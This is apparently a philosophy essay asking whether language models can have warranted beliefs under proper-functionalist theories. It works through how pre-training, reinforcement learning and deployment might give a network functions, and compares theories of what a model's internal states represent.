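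An animal's own body provides a quicker kind of feedback. The heart pumps blood, which keeps the animal alive, and a living animal keeps repairing its heart, so earlier beats help explain why the heart is still there. Graham takes this idea from Peter McLaughlin, and it gives functions even to the organs of a mule, which is sterile. Likewise, a capacity for forming true beliefs would have that function if those beliefs benefited the creature and the creature kept the capacity because of that benefit.

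Trial-and-error learning, like natural selection, involves variation, consequences and lasting change. A four-year-old learning to tie his shoes moves his fingers in many ways. When a movement works, he gets what he wants and perhaps some praise, and his brain changes so that he is more likely to repeat it. The brain structure that lets him tie his shoes exists because tying them benefited him, so tying shoes is its function. It can have this function even if he doesn't know he is learning and his ancestors never wore shoes.

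People also learn some abilities without a series of trials. Graham gives these abilities derived functions, an idea he takes from Millikan. For example, evolution has given birds that nest on crowded beaches the ability to learn to recognise their own chicks, which birds on cliff ledges don't need because they hardly ever meet other chicks. The function of this ability to learn is to adapt the bird to its surroundings, and whatever the bird learns through it inherits a function. A skill learned by trial and error gets a function both from its own successes and from the capacity to learn.

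The amount of history that warrant requires therefore depends on the kind of feedback. A new organ has no function the first time it works, however useful it is, because its usefulness doesn't yet help explain why it still exists. It gains a function once its good effects help to keep it in existence. Graham concludes that warrant needs some history, but perhaps far less than a theory based on evolution would suggest, though he says he hasn't worked out how much any particular case requires. For a belief-forming process, a short period of feedback would be enough in principle, provided the feedback preserved the process because its beliefs were true.

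### Millikan and Burge

Much of Graham's theory of functions comes from Millikan, who uses it to explain knowledge. Roughly, she holds that knowledge is true belief produced by processes working in the circumstances for which evolution designed them to yield truth. A brain in a vat fails this condition, but Millikan and Graham need not disagree about the vat, because her condition is for knowledge and Graham's is for a weaker standing.

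They differ more over how much functions depend on evolution. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan maintains that something entirely new and unique to one individual can have a biological function in a sense defined by evolutionary history. Graham accepts derived functions, but he also thinks that trial-and-error learning gives functions directly, whatever the source of the ability to learn. It is still disputed whether the traditional theory can assign new functions to what an individual acquires during its life. Critics including Garson doubt that it can, and Roloff defends functions like Millikan's against them in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*.

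Millikan also describes her definition of function as closer to a theoretical definition than to an analysis of the ordinary concept. A chemist can define gold by its atomic structure even if some people would call a convincing imitation gold. If her definition works in the same way, an imagined case that conflicts with our intuitions counts for less against it. Graham cannot fully defend his theory of warrant in this way, because he supports it partly by appealing to the judgement that the brain in the vat has warranted beliefs.

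Burge agrees with Graham that warrant depends on functioning well, but denies that the relevant functions are biological. He sees a "root mismatch" between biological success and truth. A rabbit that flees from every rustle will usually be wrong that a fox is near, but it may outlive a rabbit that waits to make sure. Biological success depends on practical results, and accuracy isn't a practical result. Burge holds that perception has the function of representing things accurately simply because that is what perceiving is, and that we can know this without studying evolution.

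Graham replies in another 2014 paper that accuracy can be a biological function, and that our visual systems have it. The rabbit example shows that false beliefs can be useful, but beliefs can also be useful because they are true, since a rabbit that misjudged the distance to its burrow would soon be in danger. On Graham's account, however, whether truth helped a process persist is a factual question for each process. Burge holds that any system that really perceives or forms beliefs has accuracy as its function, whatever kept it in existence.

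Burge and Graham also disagree about why someone deceived by a demon can still have warranted beliefs. Graham finds Burge's explanation inadequate and instead proposes two grades of warrant. A process that is reliable in normal conditions confers one of these grades in every world where it functions normally. On Burge's account, as *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement* points out, a creature can gain warrant from vision without visual consciousness, so a machine's lack of conscious experience would not by itself prevent it from having warranted perceptual beliefs.

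### True by luck, with every faculty in order

Plantinga found a case that meets his four conditions without being knowledge. He imagines parking his Chevrolet van in a space reserved for Notre Dame's football coach, whose staff tow it away and destroy it. He has also just won another Chevrolet van in a contest, but he doesn't know about either event. When someone asks what he drives, he says "a Chevrolet van". His faculties are working properly in the kind of environment they are for, but his answer is true only by accident.

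A language model with frozen weights could be right in much the same way. Suppose it learned in training who a town's mayor was, and she then lost one election and won the next. The model's answer is correct today, but it would have given the same answer while she was out of office.

Plantinga's response was to require that the immediate situation, as well as the general environment, not be misleading. He first tried to define this with probabilities. Let D be everything about the situation that the believer's faculties can detect, and let S be any further fact about it. The situation is favourable to a belief B if no such S makes

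P(B | D and S) < r,

where r is some reasonably high probability. For the van, S is the fact that the coach's staff have destroyed it. Thad Botham showed that this definition excludes too much. You see your neighbour Paul across the street and recognise him, but at that moment his uncle in London is telling a friend, falsely, that Paul has an identical twin who is visiting him. Given the uncle's remark, it is less probable that the man you see is Paul, yet you plainly know that it is.

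Boyce and Plantinga therefore suggest that a situation is unfavourable only if it includes an undetectable fact that contradicts an assumption the faculty relies on, such as that the clock is running or that the old van still exists. They admit that this idea is hard to define and expect someone to find another counterexample. These cases are less of a problem for Graham's and Bergmann's views, because a belief, such as the one about the van, can be warranted in the weaker sense without being knowledge.

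### Beliefs that rest on strange grounds

A more troubling objection is that a good design plan could connect a belief to almost anything. Gage and McAllister, in *A Phenomenal Conservatist Response to Proper Functionalism*, imagine Skyler, who finds herself convinced that God exists whenever she sees a certain kind of plastic pink flamingo. She has taken a drug that she knows can cause random convictions, and she tries to stop believing but can't. The belief actually comes not from the drug but from God, who designed her to respond to these flamingos this way. It therefore meets all four of Plantinga's conditions, but it hardly looks like knowledge. Gage and McAllister add a fifth condition, that a belief must rest on evidence that indicates its truth from the believer's point of view.

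Bergmann's requirement about defeaters may handle the case of Skyler, who regards her own belief as baseless, but it does not handle a case from Chris Tucker, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A teacher comes to believe Gödel's incompleteness theorem solely because he believes that his students hate a certain beer. The theorem is a necessary truth, so a process that always produces belief in it can never produce a false belief, and a good design plan aimed at truth could include that process. But the students' taste in beer gives the teacher no reason to believe the theorem.

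Bergmann bases his general answer on a remark of Thomas Reid's. The feeling of touching a table has no logical connection with the belief that the table is hard, and it doesn't resemble hardness. We form the belief anyway, and it is justified. If that response is appropriate because of our design, creatures with a different design could have appropriate responses that seem bizarre to us. This argument is persuasive about touch, where it is hard to say what else connects the feeling with the belief, but much less persuasive about mathematics, because we know what support for a theorem looks like.

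Proper functionalists can also reply that, on a theory based on feedback, the teacher's habit would need a history in which believing the theorem benefited him and this benefit sustained the habit. Such a history is possible but far-fetched. Networks, however, do form odd connections, such as the one between marginal annotations and diseases. If such a shortcut persisted because it led to correct diagnoses, a proper functionalist would have trouble explaining what was wrong with it in the hospital where it developed.

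Tucker also describes a design plan that makes people commit a logical fallacy in circumstances where it usually leads to the truth. They might reason that if it has rained the street is wet, that it hasn't rained, and that the street is therefore dry. This works very well in a town where only rain ever wets the streets. The encyclopedia suggests borrowing a reply from Goldman, who cites psychologists' work on the mental shortcuts people use to judge probabilities. These shortcuts break the rules of probability theory but, according to some of the psychologists, give quick and mostly accurate answers in the real world. If people's beliefs can be justified when they are formed this way, a fallacy that suits its environment seems less objectionable.

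### Knowledge from a fault

Other critics argue that a faculty can produce knowledge even when it isn't working as it should. In William Hasker's example, a random mutation makes Geoffrey blind but lets the visual part of his brain sense magnetic fields, which he uses to find his way around the neighbourhood. He seems to know where he is, although nothing designed that part of his brain for navigation.

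Plantinga answers that a mutation might have given Geoffrey a new design plan, since evolution supplies design plans through mutation. For the case where it hasn't, he compares Geoffrey to a radio that works better after a small rock falls on it. We hesitate to call the radio either broken or in working order, and he thinks we should hesitate about Geoffrey's warrant too. Graham's theory gives a more definite answer. Geoffrey's new sense has no function when he first uses it, but acquires one once it keeps him out of trouble and persists for that reason, so only the first few beliefs it gives him are in doubt.

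Feldman's example comes from a real case. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described autistic twins who could apparently see at a glance that 111 matches had fallen from a box, and could tell whether a six-digit or even eight-digit number was prime. Feldman thinks the twins knew how many matches there were because they departed from the human design plan. Plantinga doubts that they could even have had beliefs about primes, since they seemed to lack the concept of multiplication. He also questions whether their faculties were malfunctioning when they counted the matches, since nobody calls it a malfunction that Mozart could hear a whole piece in his head and write it down.

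This defence makes the theory harder to test. If we can always credit an unusually successful mind with its own design plan, no success will count as a departure from the plan. A theory based on feedback is less flexible, because a process's history determines its function whether or not we admire the results.

That also makes the theory vulnerable to an objection from Todd Long. In his example, a demon deceives two groups of people who have the same experiences and beliefs. One group forms its beliefs as its design plan specifies, while the other forms them contrary to its own plan. On Bergmann's theory, only the first group's beliefs can be justified. Long finds this hard to accept, since the second group responds to its experiences exactly as the first does. Bergmann replies that the second group's responses seem fitting to us only because we imagine those people functioning properly.

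## Whether training gives a network functions

On Graham's theory, a process confers warrant only if past feedback gave it the function of forming true beliefs. Training repeatedly corrects a network, but it is not obvious that this gives the network functions. Philosophers developed theories of function for traits such as hearts and zebra stripes, which spread or persisted because animals that had them did better than animals that did not. Gradient descent can produce a network without any such competition between variants.

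### A network with one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is (w − 1)², so it does best when w is 1. The slope of the loss is 2(w − 1). If training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.25, the first three steps go as follows.

| Weight | Loss | Slope | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | −0.5 | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 |

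Each step halved the weight's distance to 1. The training program ran one network, calculated how a small change in its weight would affect the loss, and changed the weight accordingly. It never ran competing networks with different weights and discarded those that did worse.

Selection could also have taken the weight from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75. A programmer could make three copies of the network with weights of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which have losses of 2.25, 1 and 0.25, and keep the best. Three more copies, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, would have losses of about 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06, and the programmer would again keep the best. But the programmer keeps the weight of 0.75 because a network with that weight performed best, whereas gradient descent sets the weight to 0.75 before any network has used it.

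On Wright's analysis, a thing has a function only if it is there because of what it does. When training has just raised a weight from 0.5 to 0.75, the new value is there because of what a slight increase from 0.5 would have done, not because of anything the new value has done.

This objection is weaker once the weight has settled. At w = 1 the slope is zero, so further training leaves the weight alone, and if something knocked it down to 0.9, the next step would bring it back up to 0.95. The weight's effect on the loss now helps to explain why it stays where it is. (A slope of zero isn't always a sign of success. If the loss were (w² − 1)², training that began at exactly w = 0 would stay there, with a loss of 1.)

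Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which engineers call weight decay. If the one-weight network lost 1% of its weight at each step, the weight would settle at about 0.98, where the shrinkage and the corrections balance. If the weight then no longer affected the loss, the corrections would stop and it would halve about every 69 steps. This is much like Graham's example of the heart, which keeps itself in repair by keeping the animal alive. In both cases something persists because of an effect it continues to have, whether or not it has rivals.

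Gradient descent is therefore a poor match for natural selection, but it can still be a kind of feedback that Graham recognises. This feedback maintains whatever lowers the loss, which need not be the production of truths.

### Learning from answers the model has tried

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers, is much closer to the way Graham's four-year-old learns to tie his shoes. Suppose a user asks for Australia's capital, and a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2 and "Sydney" a probability of 0.8. The system samples ten answers and gets "Canberra" twice and "Sydney" eight times. A checking program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.2. In a common method, the training program makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. The reward for "Canberra"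 is 0.8 above the average and the reward for "Sydney" is 0.2 below it, so the model becomes more likely to answer "Canberra".

In reinforcement learning, the model actually produces variant answers, and the rewards for those answers change the model. Like trial and error, this method can only reward an answer that the model produces. If the model gave the correct answer, "Canberra", a probability of one in a million, ten samples would almost certainly not include it, and there would be no correct answer to reward. Pre-training doesn't have this limitation, because it makes "Canberra" more probable whenever that word comes next in the text, however unlikely the model was to produce it.

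Both kinds of training, however, use slopes to work out how to change the weights. In reinforcement learning, the competing alternatives are answers rather than sets of weights. That is no reason to deny that the model learns by trial and error, since a child who tries out different movements also has only one brain. There is a better reason to doubt that a model learns by trial and error when preference tuning trains it directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Another model may have written both answers, in which case the model in training has tried neither.

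A proper functionalist could therefore accept functions from reinforcement learning and reject functions from pre-training. The disposition to answer "Canberra" would then get no function from its original training, since the model presumably learned the answer in pre-training. One reply is that recent feedback can give an old trait a function. If the model gave the answer during later training and kept the disposition partly because the answer earned a reward, the disposition would have the right kind of history. However, later training can't cover every fact the model learned, so many of its beliefs would lack such a history.

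### Whether circuits compete

In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) defends his generalised selected-effects theory, on which a trait's function is an activity that caused it to reproduce or persist more than its rivals in a population. Functions can therefore arise without reproduction. Neurons have no offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do, and Garson thinks this is enough to give them new functions. He makes the same claim about an infant who learns that a piercing cry gets the father's attention better than a softer one.

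Without the restriction to populations, the theory would imply that rocks have functions. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks a hard rock has malfunctioned if it erodes. Garson originally answered that members of a population affect one another's chances of persisting, and rocks scattered on a beach don't. His critics then described rocks that do, such as rocks in a tumbler, which wear one another down.

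Garson now says that members of a population must be of the same type and must affect one another's prospects by using common resources. Two hungry mice running towards the same food pellet meet this condition, since only one can get it. The relationship can also be cooperative, as when one animal helps another reach a pool of water. Rocks in a tumbler damage one another, but they share no resource that one rock could deplete.

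Developers sometimes train several networks and keep the best, and those networks could form a population. But if they train only one, any population must be inside it. The obvious candidates for its members are circuits, which are groups of weights that together do a particular job. Circuits do affect one another during training. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². If both weights are zero, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.25 raises each by 0.5. If w₁ is already 0.9 and w₂ is still zero, a step with the same learning rate raises w₂ by only 0.05, because w₁ has removed most of the error. The network that switched from memorising clock arithmetic to a general method may be a case of one circuit displacing another.

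It is debatable whether the remaining error counts as a resource. When one weight reduces the error, less is left for the other to correct, much as one mouse's meal leaves less food for the other. But a weight doesn't need error to persist, whereas a mouse needs food. Probability may be a better candidate, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so a stronger disposition to continue with "Canberra" leaves less probability for "Sydney". In pre-training, though, the program strengthens "Canberra" because that token came next in the text, not because of anything the disposition did.

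Another question is where one circuit ends and another begins. Garson wants functions to exist in nature independently of anyone's interests, so he doesn't define a population by its location. Biologists can choose to speak of the wolves of northern Idaho or the wolves of North America. If the boundaries between circuits also depended on what researchers wanted to study, circuits would not form the kind of population he needs. The boundaries needn't be perfectly sharp, however, because he accepts that it can be vague how closely the members of a population must interact.

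Brandon Conley, one of the critics Garson answers, would avoid this question by using Millikan's derived functions. On his view, a synapse can't acquire a direct function because it doesn't reproduce, but it can derive a function from the mechanism that produced it. One could extend this to networks. Circuits don't reproduce either, but engineers have copied gradient descent from project to project because it works. The method therefore has a history of reproduction, and a circuit could derive a function from it.

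This is perhaps the easiest way to get functions from pre-training. Its drawback is that if engineers keep using gradient descent because it lowers whatever loss they choose, a circuit's derived function is to help lower that loss. A circuit that helped a model continue a conspiracy theory convincingly would have the same kind of function as one that helped it name capitals. Garson has a different objection, that requiring reproduction doesn't exclude trivial cases. He cites Kenneth Schaffner's example of a machine that copies ball bearings. Smooth bearings happen to be more likely to fall into the gaps where the machine duplicates them, so they become more common, but their smoothness has no function.

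Garson's own theory allows one thing to acquire conflicting functions from different processes. The brain's reward system may have evolved to make people pursue food and sex, but in one person it may then acquire the function of making him pursue cocaine instead. Harriet Fagerberg sees such conflicts as an objection to the theory. Garson thinks they are an interesting consequence, and adds that the traditional theory allows them too.

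A circuit in a language model could have conflicting functions if pre-training gave it the function of producing likely continuations of text and later training gave it the function of answering correctly. When a popular mistake is a more likely continuation than the truth, the circuit can't do both. Graham identifies warrant with normal functioning, so he would have to say which function matters for warrant. Having a function that concerns truth would not be enough, because the circuit may have been performing the other one when it produced the belief.

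### Whether low loss does the network any good

Graham also requires that a function benefit the system that has it, and it is unclear how low loss benefits a network. Pumping blood keeps an animal alive, but a network in pre-training isn't alive. Its weights change less as it approaches a minimum of the loss, which could count as a benefit if merely lasting longer were enough. But then the clay crystals would also meet the condition, which Graham added to exclude them.

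On a strict reading of the theory, pre-training gives a network no functions. The model's belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia would therefore have no warrant, however reliable the model was about capitals.

Anyone who finds this conclusion too strict could drop the benefit condition and use Garson's definition of a population to exclude the crystals. Training could then give a network functions even if nothing were good or bad for it. But the network's circuits would have to form a population, and whether they do is at least as doubtful as whether the network can benefit from anything.

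Another option is to count benefits to people. Users benefit from correct answers, and developers keep, copy and build on the models that give them. If the system in Graham's definition includes the users and developers as well as the model, giving correct answers benefits that system and helps explain why the model is still part of it. But this feedback mostly affects whole models. A company may keep a useful model for years even though it has thousands of false beliefs about obscure people, and a particular true belief may have had no influence on the decision to keep it. People may also keep a model because they enjoy talking to it.

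Someone who thinks that advanced AI systems have interests of their own could say that true beliefs benefit the systems themselves, for example by helping them finish a task. But this makes a theory of warrant depend on a more controversial claim than the one it was meant to explain. Also, if a system acquires interests only through training, those interests can't explain why earlier stages of training kept its circuits. At most, they could give functions to circuits that survived later because they served those interests.

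### Functions from present use

Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Functions*, deny that functions require past selection. On their goal-contribution account, a trait's function is its regular contribution to an organism's biological goals, such as survival and reproduction. If a bacterium receives a gene for antibiotic resistance from another bacterium, they hold that the gene has its protective function immediately, because it already helps the bacterium survive.

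Dong and Piccinini's account has to explain how a trait can fail to perform its function. If pneumonia stopped most people's lungs from supplying enough oxygen, lungs would no longer be making their regular contribution. Dong and Piccinini answer that a trait's function is what it does when it contributes under appropriate conditions, and a pneumonia pandemic isn't an appropriate condition.

Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable*, reply that the goal-contribution account has several problems because it ignores the role of selection. In a comment on Dong and Piccinini's post, Hundertmark adds that the gene presumably has a history of selection in the bacteria it came from, so the example doesn't show that a function can exist without such a history. He also notes that Dong and Piccinini suggest counting a contribution as regular enough if natural selection could act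 on it. This makes selection part of their account again, though it only has to be possible, not to have happened.

For artifacts, Dong and Piccinini replace the organism's goals with the users' goals. A useful feature can have a function whether its inventor planned it, copied it or produced it by accident. A language model that regularly helps people by answering their questions correctly therefore has that function, even if gradient descent and reinforcement learning don't resemble natural selection.

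A designer's intentions are another possible source of functions for artifacts, and they suit Plantinga's talk of design plans. But in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argues that components of opaque neural networks don't have functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, describes his argument and replies to it. (Metasemantics is the study of what gives a word or an internal state its meaning.)

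The paper proposes that AI systems have "deployment functions". A whole system has the deployment function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text. A component's function is whatever it does to help the system perform its function, even if no engineer knows that the component exists.

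*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* supports this with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because it contains minerals that form tiny plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans couldn't have imagined these structures, but the paper argues that forming them was a function of the minerals, because that is how the minerals helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

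The example works well against Hurshman because it shows that people can give a component a function without having any beliefs about it. It works less well against theories based on history. If Roman builders kept using this recipe because their harbours lasted, past success also explains why the minerals were there. To separate the two theories, we would need to imagine a builder who found the recipe by chance and used it once. It is less obvious that the minerals in his batch had a function, though Dong and Piccinini would presumably say they did.

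Deployment functions also make it hard to say that a component that has never worked is malfunctioning. If a component has a function because it contributes to the system's success, one that has never contributed seems to have no function, and so can't malfunction. Graham avoids this problem for malformed hearts by assigning functions to types. A similar answer is possible for a network component that usually works but fails on one question, or that works in one copy of the network but is damaged in another. It is harder to apply to a component that has failed in every copy from the start.

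The paper's main argument is that deployment functions fit what researchers are trying to explain. People who study a network's internal states usually want to know how those states help with the tasks we now use it for, and why they sometimes fail. Those tasks may differ from what the network's training rewarded.

If Hurshman is right, Plantinga's theory of warrant can't rely on a design plan for each component. Engineers may still intend the whole chatbot to answer truthfully, but when it gives a wrong birth date, their intentions don't determine whether a part malfunctioned or every part worked properly and the system wasn't good enough. A proper functionalist would have to judge the system as a whole or find the components' functions in its training history.

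If a model's functions come from its deployment, its belief about Canberra could have warrant as soon as someone deployed it to answer factual questions, provided that the relevant components were working properly and reliably. Training would matter only because it produced those components. But if a company redeployed the same weights to write adventure stories, their function would change and the belief could lose its warrant. This is a strange result, because a geography teacher's belief about Canberra doesn't become less warranted when she resigns to write novels. Dong and Piccinini's account has the same consequence if users' goals determine what a model is for, and it also has to handle users who want different things from the same model at the same time.

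(In fairness, neither proposal is a theory of warrant. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* uses deployment functions to explain what a system's states represent, where it is less strange for the answer to depend on human purposes.)

Garson points out that if a theory explains all representation by functions, it can't base those functions on intentions, because an intention already represents something. Deployment functions avoid this circularity only if human minds get their contents in some other way, such as through evolution. An AI system's states would then have content only because of the people who use it.

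### What a model's states are about

A model's belief about Canberra can have warrant only if the model has a state that is about Canberra. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and sends plausible replies to one of the islanders. It can reply suitably to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and seems to have no way to connect the word with one. A model trained only on text may be in the same position.

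According to teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its function. In a standard example, a certain kind of brain activity helped ancestral frogs survive because it carried information about flies. The same activity in today's frogs therefore has the function of carrying that information, and so it represents flies.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models can meet such conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have survived evolution, learning or training because it carried that information. Text can supply the information, since the people who write it perceive and act in the world. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities through long chains of testimony, though Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language models differ substantially from people in depending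 completely on others' words.

They describe two ways a network could get the history of selection. The more straightforward is fine-tuning for accurate answers. An answer's accuracy depends on how the world is, so an internal state that survives this training because it leads to accurate answers survives because of the information it carries about the world. They propose more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, especially in narrow domains with strict rules. For example, a model that predicts legal moves in a board game does better if its states track the board, and Othello-GPT's states do.

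If this is right, a camera or a robot body would be neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent things in the world. A model that receives images could still represent only patterns of pixels if training never selected its states for carrying information about anything else.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) also applies teleosemantics to language models but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that a pre-trained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings of answers. On this view, the state behind "Canberra" concerns what people think about Australia's capital rather than the capital itself.

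The argument about fine-tuning has some force. If every rater wrongly believed that Sydney was the capital, training would strengthen the internal states that led the model to answer "Sydney", so which states survive depends on the raters' beliefs. But if raters check the answers in an atlas, a state that helps the model agree with them also helps it agree with the atlas. The raters' beliefs would then be one of the steps connecting the state to the city. The frog raises a similar problem. Its ancestors' detectors would also have responded to other small dark moving things, and philosophers still disagree about whether the frog represents flies or merely small dark moving things.

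The argument is less convincing for training on checkable rewards. When a program tests a piece of code, the code passes or fails regardless of what anyone believes about it. Someone chose the tests, but that choice doesn't make each reward a report of a human belief.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to Coelho Mollo and Millière's use of selection. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, so its own encounters with the world explain why good detectors survived. A language model that gives a wrong answer loses only a rater's approval. Cojocariu argues that its training relies on the raters' connection with the world and doesn't give the model one of its own. He thinks words connect with the world through what an organism has already encountered. A child can recognise and reach for cats before she learns the word "cat", whereas a language model starts with the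 words.

This identifies a real difference between frogs and models, but it isn't clear that the difference matters for content, because a historian can think about an ancient city she knows only from books. Cojocariu could answer that the historian has seen other cities, and that her idea of the ancient one depends on having seen them. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that their two conditions concern how information reaches a state and why the state persists, and that neither requires direct contact. The disagreement is therefore about whether theories first developed for frogs should also require direct contact, which frogs always have.

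Some theories of content rely less on selection. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers the view that a system can represent something by having states arranged in the same pattern. In a rat's brain, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be strongly connected, and the rat may use this arrangement to plan a route. The map of cities in Llama-2's activations is a similar arrangement. But Williams warns that such correspondences are very common and may be accidental or reflect some other structure. Llama-2's map could reflect patterns in the text, if neighbouring cities tend to appear in the same passages. The arrangement can give the states content about the world only if the system uses it in a way that explains the system's success at a task. Williams considers this a live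 empirical possibility for models trained on text.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) separates the meaning of a model's words from the content of its internal states. He doubts that language models have mental states that are about anything, but argues that their outputs can still be meaningful because the models use words from an existing language. If he is right, a model's output "Canberra is the capital of Australia" can be a true sentence even if nothing in the model represents Australia.

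A sentence of that kind could inform a user, but the model would still have no belief for a theory of warrant to assess. Warrant applies only to states that can be true or false, and a state without content can be neither. A reliabilist would have no true beliefs to count. A proper functionalist might find that every circuit was working as it should, but a healthy heart also works as it should without being right or wrong about anything.

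If the model's states have content, we need to know what that content is before we can tell whether the model is wrong. Suppose that most people came to believe that Sydney was Australia's capital, that new text and raters' judgements reflected this mistake, and that a model trained on them answered "Sydney". The table shows what the theories of content imply about the model's internal state.

| What the state represents | What it gets right or wrong | True or false |
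|---|---|---|
| Which words occur together | In this text, "Sydney" usually follows "the capital of Australia is" | True |
| What people believe | Most people think that Sydney is the capital | True |
| Which city is the capital | Sydney is the capital | False |

If the state represents word patterns or human beliefs, the model has made no mistake, and its belief could be fully warranted even though "Sydney" gives the user the wrong capital. If the state represents the capital itself, the belief is false, but it could still be warranted in Graham's sense if the process that formed it had the function of producing truths and was working normally. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the model can therefore be wrong about Australia, which is necessary for it to have a warranted belief about Australia.

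## What training selects for: likely text, approval or truth

If training does give a network functions, then on Graham's account the model's belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia has warrant only if past feedback preserved the process behind it because that process produced true beliefs. But training never compares an answer with Australia itself. Pre-training compares the model's predictions with text, preference tuning uses people's ratings, and training on checkable rewards uses whatever the checking program tests.

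### Matching the frequencies in the text

Engineers call the average pre-training loss over a text the cross-entropy. If p(x) is how often the continuation x follows a certain passage, and q(x) is the probability that the model gives it, the cross-entropy for that passage is

L(q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x),

where the sum covers every possible continuation.

Suppose 70% of the texts that answer some question repeat a myth and the other 30% give the truth. If a model assigns probability q to the myth and 1 − q to the truth, its loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

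| Probability the model gives the myth | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.23 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |

The best value is 0.70, because the slope of the loss, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only there. A model that was almost certain of the truth would do far worse than one that was almost certain of the myth. The result holds for any number of continuations, since one can rewrite the loss as

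L(q) = L(p) + Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

and the last sum is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text.

A system that always outputs the most likely answer would repeat this myth every time, and one that samples from the model's probabilities would repeat it seven times in ten. If the function of the process is to predict text, neither system is malfunctioning. Theorists can describe pre-training without mentioning truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in a framework by Kalai and Vempala, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it generates a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, so repeating one of Wikipedia's mistakes is not a hallucination.

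### When the truth helps to predict text

The myth example leaves out the context, which a real model can use. Suppose a quarter of the texts are reference works, which repeat the myth 10% of the time, and the rest are forum posts, which repeat it 90% of the time. The overall frequency is still 70%. But a model that can distinguish the two minimizes its loss by giving the myth a probability of 0.1 in a reference work and 0.9 in a forum post, which lowers the loss from 0.61 to about 0.33.

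To make such predictions on many subjects, a model needs to work out what a careful writer would say. Careful writers tend to agree because they check their claims against the same world, so an internal state that tracks the truth would help to predict them all. The case is even clearer for arithmetic, because no model can memorise every sum that might appear in a text, and one that can add will predict correct sums better than one that can't.

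Some evidence suggests that pre-trained models distinguish between sources. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models at different stages of training, from five families and mostly with 7 or 8 billion weights. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it shifted the model's probabilities towards that option. In every base model (one that has only been pre-trained), the shift was larger when the claim came from a professor who specialised in the topic than when it came from a stranger who was almost always wrong.

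But the difference was small. In the base models, the stranger's claim had about the same effect as only mentioning the option, and the professor's claim added roughly one unit of log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. An insistent user also moved the models more than a professor who just stated an answer. This looks more like rough sensitivity to how people usually respond to claims than a dependable way of finding the truth. These results also concern claims in the prompt, whereas in the experiments with implanted facts, the apparent credibility of the documents had little effect on what the models learned from them.

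### False answers from true text

Pre-training would produce some false answers even if every sentence in the training text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this by comparing two tasks, generating statements and classifying them as valid or erroneous. In the classification test, half of the statements come from the training source, which contains no errors, and half are plausible errors picked at random. The model serves as the classifier. It accepts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

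generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

The proof considers the two ways a classifier can fail. If it accepts a tenth of all possible errors, each has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates those errors more than a tenth of the time. If it rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the text, the model gives at least a tenth of its probability, less δ, to rejected statements. Each valid statement among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones together account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of that probability goes to errors. Adding the bounds from the two cases gives the formula, which has a factor of 2 because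 valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

Suppose the only question is one person's birthday, and the model, having no information about it, gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and the model rejects every date, including the right one. Its classification error is 50%, and δ is zero because it accepts nothing. The formula gives 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, as the minimum rate at which the model generates wrong dates. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

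Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pre-training. If the model gave the accepted statements too much total probability, scaling down all their probabilities would lower the loss, so further training would tend to remove the difference. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never make an error, but it would predict text very poorly.

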